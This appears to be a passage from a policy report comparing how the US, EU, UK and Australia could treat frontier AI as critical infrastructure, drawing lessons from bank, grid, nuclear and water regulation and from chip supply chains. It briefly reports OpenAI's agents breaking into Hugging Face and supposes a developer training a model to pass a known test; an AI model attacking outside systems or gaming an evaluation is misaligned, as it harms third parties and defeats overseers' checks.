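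The rule could be very broad. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that its 2024 proposal would apply to about 316,000 entities. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the final rule should take effect in early 2027 and cover any company in the 16 sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones. Many companies asked CISA to narrow that scope, but nobody outside government knows whether the final text does.

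Designating AI would probably change little here. A large model developer is already likely to count as an information technology company, so the rule would cover it without a new sector. A new sector might not be covered automatically, because the list of 16 sectors comes from a 2013 presidential directive, according to the National Law Review. If the final rule uses that list, CISA might have to amend the rule, or Congress might have to amend the act, to cover a seventeenth sector. That gap would affect small developers most.

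CIRCIA also reflects an older idea of harm, in which the reporting company is the victim. A company must report an event that jeopardises its information or systems without lawful authority and does substantial damage, such as a serious loss of confidentiality or a disruption of its operations. Hugging Face suffered that kind of incident when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. OpenAI's systems were the source of the attack, and the definition doesn't clearly require a company to report what its software did to somebody else. If Congress wants developers to report such incidents as well as victims, it will have to write that duty separately.

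More reporting rules would add to companies' compliance burden. The GAO reviewed 117 federal cyber-reporting rules at 37 agencies and found that 80 overlapped with another rule, according to CyberScoop's *CIRCIA* page. The proposed CIRCIA rule would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it has already reported to another agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

### Can CISA do the job?

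CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025. Shortly before the June 2026 executive order on AI, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer. It was also not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. An industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Some experts told Axios they had doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts.

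The government is now rebuilding CISA, although the President's budget proposed cutting up to another 766 full-time posts. In June, CISA began recruiting 329 people, and Markwayne Mullin, who succeeded Noem, told lawmakers that it would recruit about 600 over the next year. MeriTalk reported that by 9 September at least 250 candidates had tentative offers and were waiting for security clearances and other checks. The first wave of recruitment was mostly for posts in emergency communications, infrastructure security and regional offices, which do little to give CISA people who understand how a frontier model works.

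CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, is also changing how the agency decides what is critical. A 2013 executive order had the government identify companies where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, known as "Section 9" entities. Andersen says this didn't work well, because telling a company that it was on the list didn't tell it what to protect. CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that he compared the process that supports a large bank's bulk payments, which the country needs to keep working, with one of the bank's branches, which it doesn't.

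For AI, CISA would use this approach to identify the services that hospitals or agencies rely on, the machines, staff and software behind them, and how long those would take to recover. A week-long outage of the developer's training computers might not get the same priority. This measures dependence better than a list of sectors or companies, but it requires engineers who can map a system in detail, and CISA is short of them.

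Andersen doesn't regard AI itself as critical infrastructure. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he told an airport-security conference that AI is "generated and derived from" things that critical infrastructure provides. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he added, citing data centres and communications. This distinction is odd, because banking software also depends on electricity and telephone lines, yet the government counts information technology as its own critical infrastructure sector. His position makes more sense as a judgement about present dependence, since a data centre fire today would cut hospitals off from their records, while the loss of one model might not.

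### Who would lead

Other parts of the government have already taken over much of the work that CISA would do as the lead agency for AI. Johnson notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have larger roles under Trump. Commerce includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for AI. A draft of the June order that Axios saw would have had Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with help from CISA, the White House and the National Security Agency. Finding flaws and warning operators about them had been CISA's central job. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

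Each candidate for lead agency would see the problem differently. Commerce knows the companies and the technical standards, but it also promotes American technology exports. Treasury has long experience with banks, which are among AI's heaviest users, but little reason to know how a hospital or a water company uses a model. Homeland Security has the councils and the links to other sectors. If the President chose Commerce, it would still need CISA's approval under ANCHOR-CI for the members of its own AI council. If the memorandum naming a lead agency did not account for that rule, two agencies would be in charge of the same meetings.

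None of the federal announcements from October to early December 2026 designated AI. In October, CISA released its five-year strategy, *CISA 2030*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that CISA will support White House work on a National Risk Register and analyse infrastructure data to decide where its resources should go. The strategy treats AI and quantum computing as technologies for CISA to assess, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026). On 8 October, two House Democrats, Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson, reintroduced a bill to create an AI security task force inside CISA. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force* says that the task force would review existing security efforts, advise organisations that use AI, identify staff shortages and brief Congress twice a year. The bill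 remained a proposal and would put no duties on developers.

On 2 December, the government said it was working with industry to prepare for AI-enabled hacking. *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, quotes the statement. The statement lists AI developers, cloud providers and chip companies as "the key components of the SI ecosystem" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence), then adds "our critical infrastructure providers" as a further group. This wording suggests that officials didn't think of AI developers as critical infrastructure. But a press statement isn't a legal definition, and cloud providers, which it puts in the first group, already belong to the information technology sector.

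### The European Union: three laws and a gap

The EU has no AI sector either, but it regulates much of what AI runs on. The main law is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that entered into force in January 2023. Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them for being late.

NIS2 covers companies based on their size and the type of service they provide, so most don't need to be individually designated. The sectors it lists as highly critical include cloud computing and data centre services. A provider is generally in scope if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It must manage its cyber risks, including those from its suppliers, and its managers must approve the measures. It must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours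 and a final report within a month. For "essential" entities, which include large cloud and data centre companies, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A Commission regulation of October 2024 defines "significant" numerically for these businesses. A cloud provider must report if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if availability is limited for more than an hour for 5 percent of its EU users or a million of them, whichever is fewer. A frontier developer held to this standard would have to report outages that its customers now learn about from a status page.

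Whether NIS2 applies to an AI developer depends on how it provides its model. Neither of the directive's lists of sectors mentions AI developers, but its definition of cloud computing covers on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its recitals include software sold as a service. A company that answers millions of requests over the internet arguably offers that, even if it rents the computers. A company that publishes its weights for others to download doesn't, so a developer could be covered when it hosts a model but not when customers run the same model themselves.

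The directive also leaves a gap for training centres. It covers data centre services, and its recitals exclude buildings that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own building would therefore fall outside the directive, unless the building also supports a service that is in scope.

NIS2 covers a model corrupted by an attacker better than the directive on critical entities does. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so corrupted answers could count even if the service never stopped. NIS2 doesn't cover a model that works as designed and helps a user do harm, but the EU AI Act has separate rules for that risk.

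The critical-entities directive adds little for AI because it exempts digital infrastructure. It leaves the security of data centres to NIS2, including protection against physical events such as fire and theft. Member states set the size of fines under the critical-entities directive.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, comes closest to covering a company that offers only a model. Since 17 January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to include certain terms in their contracts. These include rights to information and, for important functions, audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. The definition of technology services is broad enough to include a rented AI model, so a developer can take on obligations because a bank is its customer, even if no official has designated it.

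The most important suppliers also get a supervisor. The three EU financial authorities decide whether a supplier is critical by considering how much damage its failure would do to finance, how many important firms rely on it, whether they use it for important functions and how easily they could replace it. These criteria come close to the measurements of dependence missing from the American debate, and the authorities can apply them because banks must submit their registers. The first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was mainly a developer of AI models. A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation.

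The supervisors have less power than their title suggests. They can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations, and a supplier that rejects a recommendation has to explain why. If a supplier withholds information, they can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. That adds up to about half a percent of annual turnover, a quarter of the NIS2 maximum. National regulators have a stronger power, which is to make banks stop using the supplier as a last resort, but this would be hard to do when most of the banks depend on it.

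### Britain: a label first, a law later

The UK government's designation of data centres in September 2024 created no duties for their operators, and they have gained none in the two years since. Cloud providers, which rent out computing, already had to comply with the Network and Information Systems Regulations, in force since May 2018. Those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover must manage cyber risks and report a substantial incident to the data-protection regulator within 72 hours. The maximum fine is £17 million.

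The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close that gap with the megawatt thresholds described earlier. It was still before Parliament when ministers tabled amendments on 19 October 2026. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would require a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Fines for the most serious breaches could reach £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is double the one in NIS2. Unlike NIS2, the bill would cover a data centre that a company runs only for itself if it can draw 10 megawatts, a threshold that a large training centre would easily meet.

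A company that offers only a model isn't on the bill's list of regulated services. It could be covered as a cloud provider, on the same reasoning as under NIS2, or through a new power to designate "critical suppliers". A regulator could use this power on a company that sells directly to an essential service if an incident at that company could cause disruption with a significant effect on the economy or society. Suppose a hospital trust buys a tool from a software company, which sends the tool's requests to a frontier model. The regulator could designate the software company. On the bill's original wording, it couldn't designate the model's developer, which doesn't sell to the trust, unless the developer also supplied another regulated body directly, even if many essential services relied on the model through other companies' products.

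### Australia: the customers decide

Australia's parliament extended the 2018 Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to "data storage or processing" in December 2021. Coverage of a data centre or cloud service depends on whose data it holds. A commercial provider's asset is covered if the provider knows that it mainly serves a government body or mainly handles business-critical data for the operator of another critical asset. Business-critical data includes personal records on at least 20,000 people. The act can therefore cover a small facility that holds hospital files but doesn't cover a huge one that trains models for its owner.

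Operators in scope must tell the government who owns and runs the asset. They must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the service, and within 72 hours if it is less serious. They also need a written programme for managing risks from hackers, staff, suppliers, intruders and natural disasters. A company without one faces a penalty of up to 5,000 penalty units, about A$1.65 million at the rate set in November 2024. That is small for a global cloud company, which would risk 2 percent of its turnover under NIS2.

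The act gives the government unusual emergency powers. If an operator can't or won't deal with a serious incident, the minister can authorise officials to order it to act. If the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister agree, the minister can also ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to intervene in the operator's systems during a cyber incident. Technology companies objected while parliament was debating this power, arguing that outsiders working in a complex system could make an incident worse. The objection is stronger for a frontier model, since few people outside its developer would know how to repair it. But the power gives the Australian government a legal way to act when a company refuses to, which an American designation would not give the US government.

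A company that offers only a model is again an uncertain case. The act doesn't mention AI developers, but a hosted model processes data, and one used by a government department could meet the customer test. The minister can also privately declare a single asset critical if it relates to one of the act's eleven sectors. A separate rule, in force since 30 May 2025, requires all businesses in Australia with turnover above A$3 million, including AI companies, to report ransom payments within 72 hours.

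### Who is in scope

The table shows each regime as it stood at the latest date given above. "Model only" means a company that sells access to a model on rented computers.

| Regime and status | Data centre | Cloud provider | Model only | Main duty and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sector system, in operation | Yes, under information technology | Yes, under information technology | Probably, under information technology | None on companies |
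| US incident reporting (CIRCIA), final rule under review in November 2026 | Probably, unless small | Probably, unless small | Probably, unless small | Report in 72 hours, ransom in 24; subpoena and court action, no direct fine |
| EU NIS2, in force | Yes, if it serves others | Yes | Arguable, as a cloud service | Manage risks, warn in 24 hours; at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| EU critical-entities directive, in force | Exempt from most duties | Exempt from most duties | Not listed | Resilience plan, report in 24 hours; set by each state |
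| EU DORA, applied since January 2025 | If it supplies financial firms | If it supplies financial firms | If it supplies financial firms | Contract terms; inspection if critical, with daily charges of up to 1% of average daily turnover |
| UK 2018 regulations, in force | No; 2024 label only | Yes | Arguable, as a cloud service | Manage risks, report in 72 hours; £17 million |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed | Yes, from 1 MW, or 10 MW for own use | Yes | Arguable, or by designation as a direct supplier | First notice in 24 hours; £17 million or 4% of turnover |
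| Australia's 2018 act, in force | Depends on its customers | Depends on its customers | Arguable, or by private declaration | Risk programme, serious incidents in 12 hours; about A$1.65 million |

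## What do the rules for banks, power grids, nuclear plants and water suppliers suggest?

The American rules for these four sectors suggest that being listed as a critical sector matters much less than having duties a regulator can enforce and people who know the technology well enough to write those duties and check compliance. In finance, electricity and nuclear power, both came only after a disaster. Parts of each regime would suit frontier AI, but they assume that operators know fairly well what their own equipment can do, an assumption that holds less well for AI.

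### Banks

In the 2008 financial crisis, trouble at certain companies that weren't banks helped freeze the markets. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability.

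*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), a federal court opinion, sets out the test for designating a company. The Council sorted the statute's ten factors into six groups. It used size, links with other companies and the lack of a substitute to judge how far the damage would spread if a company got into trouble, and borrowing, reliance on short-term funding and weak existing regulation to judge how likely that trouble was. After a designation, the Federal Reserve had to set requirements for the company's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), its cash and its exposure to any one counterparty. The company also had to write a resolution plan for winding it down without wider damage.

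Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* lists the four companies on which FSOC used the power as American International Group, Prudential, General Electric and MetLife. MetLife, an insurer, learned in July 2013 that it was under review. It submitted more than 21,000 pages, and FSOC designated it by nine votes to one in December 2014. On 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation for two reasons. FSOC had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, then dropped that step without admitting the change. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. That cost would have been hard to estimate, because the Federal Reserve hadn't yet written the standards for designated insurers.

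The government appealed, then settled in January 2018, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the last designated firms lost the label early in the first Trump administration and that FSOC has designated no firm in over a decade. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but never met between December 2019 and July 2024. FSOC's explanation was that it had selected no company to discuss. In March 2026, FSOC proposed guidance that would look first at risky activities across many firms, according to the U.S. Treasury. The guidance wasn't final when the inspectors reported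 on 30 July.

Competition is one reason to regulate activities rather than named companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes the complaint that rivals without the designation could sell the same products without the extra costs. The complaint would be stronger in AI, where the leading developer can change within a year. If a designation took as long as MetLife's 17-month review, the company could have fallen behind by the time it was designated.

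It's hard to say whether naming companies made finance safer, since none kept the label for long. FSOC judged the financial system resilient at its 29 September 2026 meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), but banks had remained under close supervision throughout.

That supervision is now getting lighter. The Federal Reserve's stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to invite comment each year on the scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes sense for a bank whose loans change slowly, but an AI developer could replace its model twice in two years. A developer that saw the test in advance could also train its model to pass. A rule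 in force since 2 November 2026 also limits two other bank regulators' formal criticisms mainly to material financial harm and breaches of the law, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs*. Bank supervisors can at least express harm in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for the danger a model poses.

FSOC's question about substitutes and the resolution plan both apply directly to AI. If 320 hospitals used a developer's model for discharge notes and the developer went bankrupt, a plan written in advance could name the company that would run the model, who would pay for the computers and how long the hospitals had to switch. Capital requirements apply less well, because extra capital might keep a struggling developer solvent but wouldn't repair a model that an attacker had corrupted.

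### Power grids

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the Midwest, the Northeast and Ontario. A joint American and Canadian task force found that several companies had broken the industry's reliability rules, according to the *Statement* (2007) of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid. The companies faced no penalties because the rules, set by an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), were voluntary. Congress passed a law in August 2005 to make such standards binding.

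FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains how NERC and FERC divide the work of setting standards. NERC writes them with the industry, under a board with no financial ties to the companies. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't write the text itself. The penalty for breaking a standard can reach $1 million a day for each violation, adjusted for inflation. More than 1,400 companies and public bodies have to comply with at least some of the standards.

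NERC first submitted 107 standards, mostly its old voluntary rules in a new form. FERC approved 83, which became enforceable in June 2007. It asked for more information on the other 24 and told companies to keep following them voluntarily in the meantime. Binding rules took effect nearly four years after the blackout, even though most of the text had already been written.

The record since then is good, apart from the deadly Texas outages of February 2021. A 2008 blackout cut off millions of people in Florida for several hours, and Florida Power & Light paid a $25 million penalty. NERC reports that operators got through two winter storms and five major hurricanes in 2024 without having to cut off customers. But the standards had been binding in Texas, as elsewhere, for more than 13 years when the 2021 outages occurred. Investigators had already examined a cold-weather failure in 2018, and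 that inquiry and the one into the 2021 outages both led to changes in the standards. Standards written in response to failures may still leave people exposed to the next one.

The law also leaves a large gap because neither NERC nor FERC can order anyone to build a power station or a power line. Power Magazine reports that NERC has warned of possible supply shortfalls in 13 of 23 areas within five years. Existing plants are also becoming less reliable. Utility Dive reports that the forced outage rate was 9.2 percent in 2025, though it rarely exceeded 8 percent in the past.

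This is the most promising model for AI, because developers have the expertise and the government can supply the penalties. Developers' published safety policies could serve as the first draft of the standards, as NERC's voluntary rules did. But grid standards can require operators to keep equipment within known limits for heat, voltage and stability, and AI developers have no comparable limits. Grid companies also share one network, so one company's mistake can cut off power to another's customers. An AI developer may gain customers when a rival's service goes down, so it has less reason to want strict rules for everyone.

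Grid regulation may reach AI companies even if AI is never designated as strategic infrastructure. In February 2025 a fault on a transmission line led data centres in the eastern grid to cut their demand by 1.8 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive. Such a sudden drop is dangerous because supply and demand have to match at every moment. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC has proposed a category called "Computational Load Entity", which could bring large data centres under its standards. Those standards would protect the grid from the data centres.

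### Nuclear plants

Nobody can run an American reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Licensing didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the worst in the history of the American nuclear industry. Industry leaders later told the NRC that they had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". Within nine months of the accident, they had set up their own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to industry testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee.

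*Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) is an insider's account by a former senior executive at Constellation Energy, which ran nuclear plants. INPO sends its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. The reports are confidential, which makes candour easier, but a bad one goes to the company's board. Pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown, and its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Some members resisted in the first five years, but senior executives reviewed the institute and gave it more authority.

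The liability rules help explain why they accepted this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an operator buys private insurance up to a set amount. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, up to a legal limit. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the plants therefore insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Victims or taxpayers may have to bear any damage above the legal limit.

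Wallace compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one in 2011. Output rose from 63 to 91 percent of potential, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. He credits self-regulation, probably too generously, because training and federal regulation also changed after the accident and operators gained 30 years of experience. He also counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence, so each company had good reason to fear another's accident as much as its own.

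After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the White House commission on offshore drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO has always worked alongside a regulator that can take away a plant's licence.

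Peer review would suit frontier AI because experienced outsiders can examine how a company works, not only its paperwork. But a visiting engineer from another utility learns little that could hurt the host's business, while one from a rival AI developer might see the methods behind the next model. An AI institute would therefore probably have to rely on its own staff to do the reviews. The nuclear insurance pool is harder to apply to AI. It works because a radiation leak comes from a known plant with a known owner, whereas AI damage may involve the developer, a software company, the user and perhaps a copy of the model that none of them controls.

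### Water

Water suppliers belong to one of the 16 critical sectors, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as lead agency. A steady run of attacks, rather than a single disaster, led the EPA to try to impose cybersecurity checks. States already inspect water systems every three years in sanitary surveys. In a memorandum of 3 March 2023, the EPA said existing regulations required those inspections to cover the security of the computers that run the equipment.

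Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court in April, arguing that it was really a new rule and that the EPA had skipped the required public notice, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October. In the agency's notice to the states, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, EPA official Fox (2023) still called attacks on water systems frequent and a significant threat, but could only encourage states to check the systems' cybersecurity voluntarily.

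The requirement lasted a little over four months. On a three-year cycle, only about one water system in nine would have been due for a survey in that time, so there is little evidence of how well it worked. NACWA, an association of wastewater utilities, recounts in *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) that water associations had opposed the requirement from the start as ineffective and burdensome. AWWA (2023), which represents drinking-water suppliers, said it wanted strong cybersecurity but that state surveys were "not the right tool for the job". That is a fair objection, since the inspectors are trained in pumps and contamination, but the withdrawal left the sector without the checks. The Mercatus Center reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked a series of American water plants in December 2023, about two months after the withdrawal, though nobody can say whether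 surveys would have helped.

An AI agency would face the same legal risk if it tried to stretch an old statute to cover model weights. The objection about burden is weaker for AI, because a frontier developer can afford a security team, while many water systems are small.

### Planning for the day prevention fails

Most of these rules aim to prevent accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI also needs standing arrangements for responding to them. Developers' safety policies set out which dangerous abilities in a model will trigger which safeguards, but include little about what cloud companies, hospitals and governments should do if the safeguards fail. According to Mengesha, companies prepare too little because each pays for its own preparation while the benefits go to everyone.

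He points to three arrangements from other fields. American lead agencies bring owners and operators together through standing channels. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so that people in different countries don't have to argue about terms in an emergency. The first is the weakest example, because the EPA, the lead agency for water, couldn't get security checks into a routine inspection.

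He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, for which a public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would compare the plans and look for gaps. If the scenario were a stolen model attacking hospital computers, the cloud provider might plan to close the accounts once the developer confirms the theft, while the developer might plan to investigate once the cloud provider has closed the accounts. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would cause a delay that a drill could expose beforehand.

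Companies could file plans they don't intend to follow. To discourage this, Mengesha suggests that a company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met, or that good plans might count towards government contracts. The registry is untested, and he accepts that the scenarios might be the wrong ones and that industry or officials might capture the process.

Some of the evidence Mengesha cites raises a further doubt about a registry. In experiments modelled on climate policy, players who didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. He thinks they expected others not to contribute. A registry would show each company what the others intend to do, but not where the threshold for catastrophe lies.

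### How far the comparisons hold

The usual objection to rules like these is that AI changes within months. Congress and FERC took nearly four years to make the grid rules binding, and Mengesha himself notes that older regimes built trust and learned by doing over decades, which AI may not allow. He suggests starting with something imperfect, because a partial arrangement now is better than a complete one after a disaster. The nuclear industry created INPO in nine months without a new law, which supports his view. Rules can also be made easier to update, as Congress did for the grid by putting the duty and penalties in the statute and leaving the technical detail to a body that can revise it. The pace of AI is therefore a strong reason to keep technical limits out of statutes and to avoid slow proceedings over single companies, but a weak reason not to regulate at all.

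A more awkward problem for the comparison is that AI models can be copied. A reactor stays where the NRC licensed it, but someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads weights that a developer has published, can run the model elsewhere, and shutting down the original doesn't stop the copy. Defenders of the comparison can reply that large models need a lot of computing power, so cloud providers can cut off many copies, which is why Mengesha wants those providers in the registry. That works less well for small models and for copies in foreign data centres. Copying does help with outages, though, an advantage no power company has. A developer can leave a spare copy of its model with another company, which would make a resolution plan for AI easier to carry out than one for a bank.

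Unlike a water system, which serves one area, an AI model may serve users on every continent. But financial and grid regulators have dealt with borders too. MetLife argued in court that it couldn't be designated because more than 30 percent of its assets were abroad, and Collyer rejected the argument. NERC's standards can apply in Canada once the authorities there approve them. A government can therefore supervise a domestic developer with customers abroad, but it will have far more trouble supervising a foreign developer that serves the country's hospitals over the internet.

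The most fundamental objection is that the operator may not know what its system can do. Mengesha cites research finding that even sophisticated tests of models' hacking ability fail to capture real-world risk. If neither the developer nor the regulator can describe how a model will behave, the regulator can't license it as safe to operate the way the NRC licenses a reactor.

Nuclear operators had been overconfident too. Before Three Mile Island, they had run reactors for a combined 400 years without a major accident, and they learned from the accident that complying with the rules hadn't made them safe. INPO responded by inspecting the people and the organisation. Reviewers at an AI company could check who has the authority to shut a system down, whether staff have practised doing it and how long it takes. They could do this without first knowing everything the model can do, but the checks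 wouldn't establish whether it was safe to switch on.

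## How dependent are countries on a few makers of advanced chips, and have laws reduced the risk?

Every country that trains or runs frontier AI depends on a few suppliers of advanced chips, most of them based in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Laws passed since 2022 have helped pay for new factories, including one in Arizona that already makes AI processors. But no country has a complete supply chain of its own. Most of the plants subsidised by European governments will make older kinds of chip, and the EU did not use its emergency powers when a dispute over one chipmaker cut off carmakers' supplies in 2025.

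### From design to packaging

Engineers design a chip with specialised software. A factory then prints the design in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. This printing step is called lithography, and the finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. For an AI processor, a packaging plant then joins the chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor in use.

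The shares below are approximate and refer to 2025. The replacement times are rough estimates based on how long comparable projects have taken.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, with about three-quarters of sales | Several years |
| AI processor design | Nvidia, with a large majority of sales | One to two years, because customers must adapt their software |
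| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, the only maker | Ten years or more |
| Contract fabrication | TSMC, with about 70 percent of revenue and more of the newest chips | Over a year to move a design, two to five to build a factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, with about 60 percent, then Micron and Samsung | Over a year to approve another maker's product |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC is the largest | Two to three years to build a plant |

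Lithography would take longest to replace. ASML, a Dutch company, shipped its first experimental extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology in 2019. A rival would also need suppliers like Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. ASML builds its light sources in California, which gives Washington some influence over where the machines go.

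In the short run, though, losing TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and most other designers, would do more damage than losing ASML. Chipmakers could keep using their installed ASML machines for some time with spare parts and maintenance, but if TSMC's factories closed, their output would stop. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but each manufacturer's process has its own design rules, so engineers would have to rework and test a chip designed for TSMC.

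Building a new factory is slower still, taking two to five years from breaking ground to ramping up production, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which also evaluates the EU's 2023 Chips Act. That range applies to companies that already know how to make the chips. For a first European plant at the leading edge, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mentions pilot production in 2030 to 2033.

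A government can cut off access to design software much faster than access to a factory. In May 2025 the United States told the main suppliers to stop selling certain design tools to China, and lifted the restriction about five weeks later. Chinese engineers could keep using software they had already installed, but couldn't count on updates or support.

China controls a chokepoint in raw materials, refining nearly all the world's primary gallium and roughly 60 percent of its germanium. It has required export licences for both since August 2023. It banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, then in November 2025 suspended the ban for about a year. Neither metal is especially rare. Refiners recover gallium while processing aluminium ore and germanium mostly from zinc, so other countries could produce more, but their refineries would need new equipment and prices high enough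 to justify the extra step.

Ordinary processors are mostly silicon and use little gallium or germanium. Gallium is more important in power chips and in the lasers that carry data between computers, and germanium is used in optical fibre. Austria approved €319 million this year for a plant in Villach where Infineon will mass-produce gallium nitride chips, according to News.at's *Österreich könnte von geplantem "Chips Act 2.0" stärker profitieren*. The plant will move chip production to Europe but will not reduce Europe's dependence on Chinese gallium.

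A separate EU law, the Critical Raw Materials Act, has covered these metals since 2024. In October 2026 the European Parliament voted 470 to 83 for changes under which the Commission would identify large companies that use critical raw materials in sectors such as advanced chips. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push export controls, €2b centre to secure critical resources* reports that those companies would have to map their supply chains and reduce weaknesses in them. The changes are still proposals, which Parliament has yet to negotiate with member states.

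### How officials measure dependence

The European Commission uses trade statistics to find products for which the EU depends on other countries. Since 2021 it has calculated three indicators for each product:

1. **Concentration of imports.** Officials take each non-EU country's share of the imports that come from outside the EU, square the shares and add them up. The threshold is 0.4.
2. **Share of imports from outside the EU.** Officials divide these imports by all imports, including trade between member states. The threshold is 0.5.
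3. **Ratio of imports to exports.** Officials divide imports from outside the EU by the EU's exports of the same product. The threshold is 1.

The Commission flags a product as a dependency only if it exceeds all three thresholds.

Suppose three countries supply 70, 20 and 10 percent of a product's imports from outside the EU. The concentration index is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. With shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, it is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Only the first product exceeds the threshold. Squaring gives the largest supplier extra weight, so a single country with more than about 63 percent of the imports is enough to put a product over the threshold.

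The other two indicators test whether Europe has an alternative. If the EU imports €100 million of the first product, €80 million of it from outside, the second indicator is 0.8. The third divides those outside imports by EU exports. If exports are €50 million, it is 1.6, and the Commission flags the product. If exports are €90 million, it is 0.89, and the Commission does not flag the product, reasoning that European makers could sell at home what they now sell abroad.

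That reasoning works poorly for chips because the simple controller in a washing machine and an advanced processor share a customs code. European exports of simple controllers can therefore hide European dependence on advanced processors, although no factory could switch from making one to making the other.

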